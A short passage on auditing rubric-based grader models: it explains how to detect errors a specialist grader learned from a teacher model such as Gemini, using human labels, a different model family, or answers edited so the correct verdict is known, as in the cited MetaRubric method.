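Finding a teacher's errors therefore requires a source of truth outside the teacher. People can label a sample of the answers the policy produces late in training, and a model from another family is a cheaper but weaker substitute. Teams can also edit answers so that the right verdict is known in advance. *MetaRubric* (2026) removes the evidence that a criterion requires and checks whether the answer still gets credit for it. For example, a team could cut the metaphor from a good bonsai answer and grade it again with both the specialist and Gemini. If both still accept it, the specialist probably learned the error from Gemini, and training on more of Gemini's labels won't fix it.
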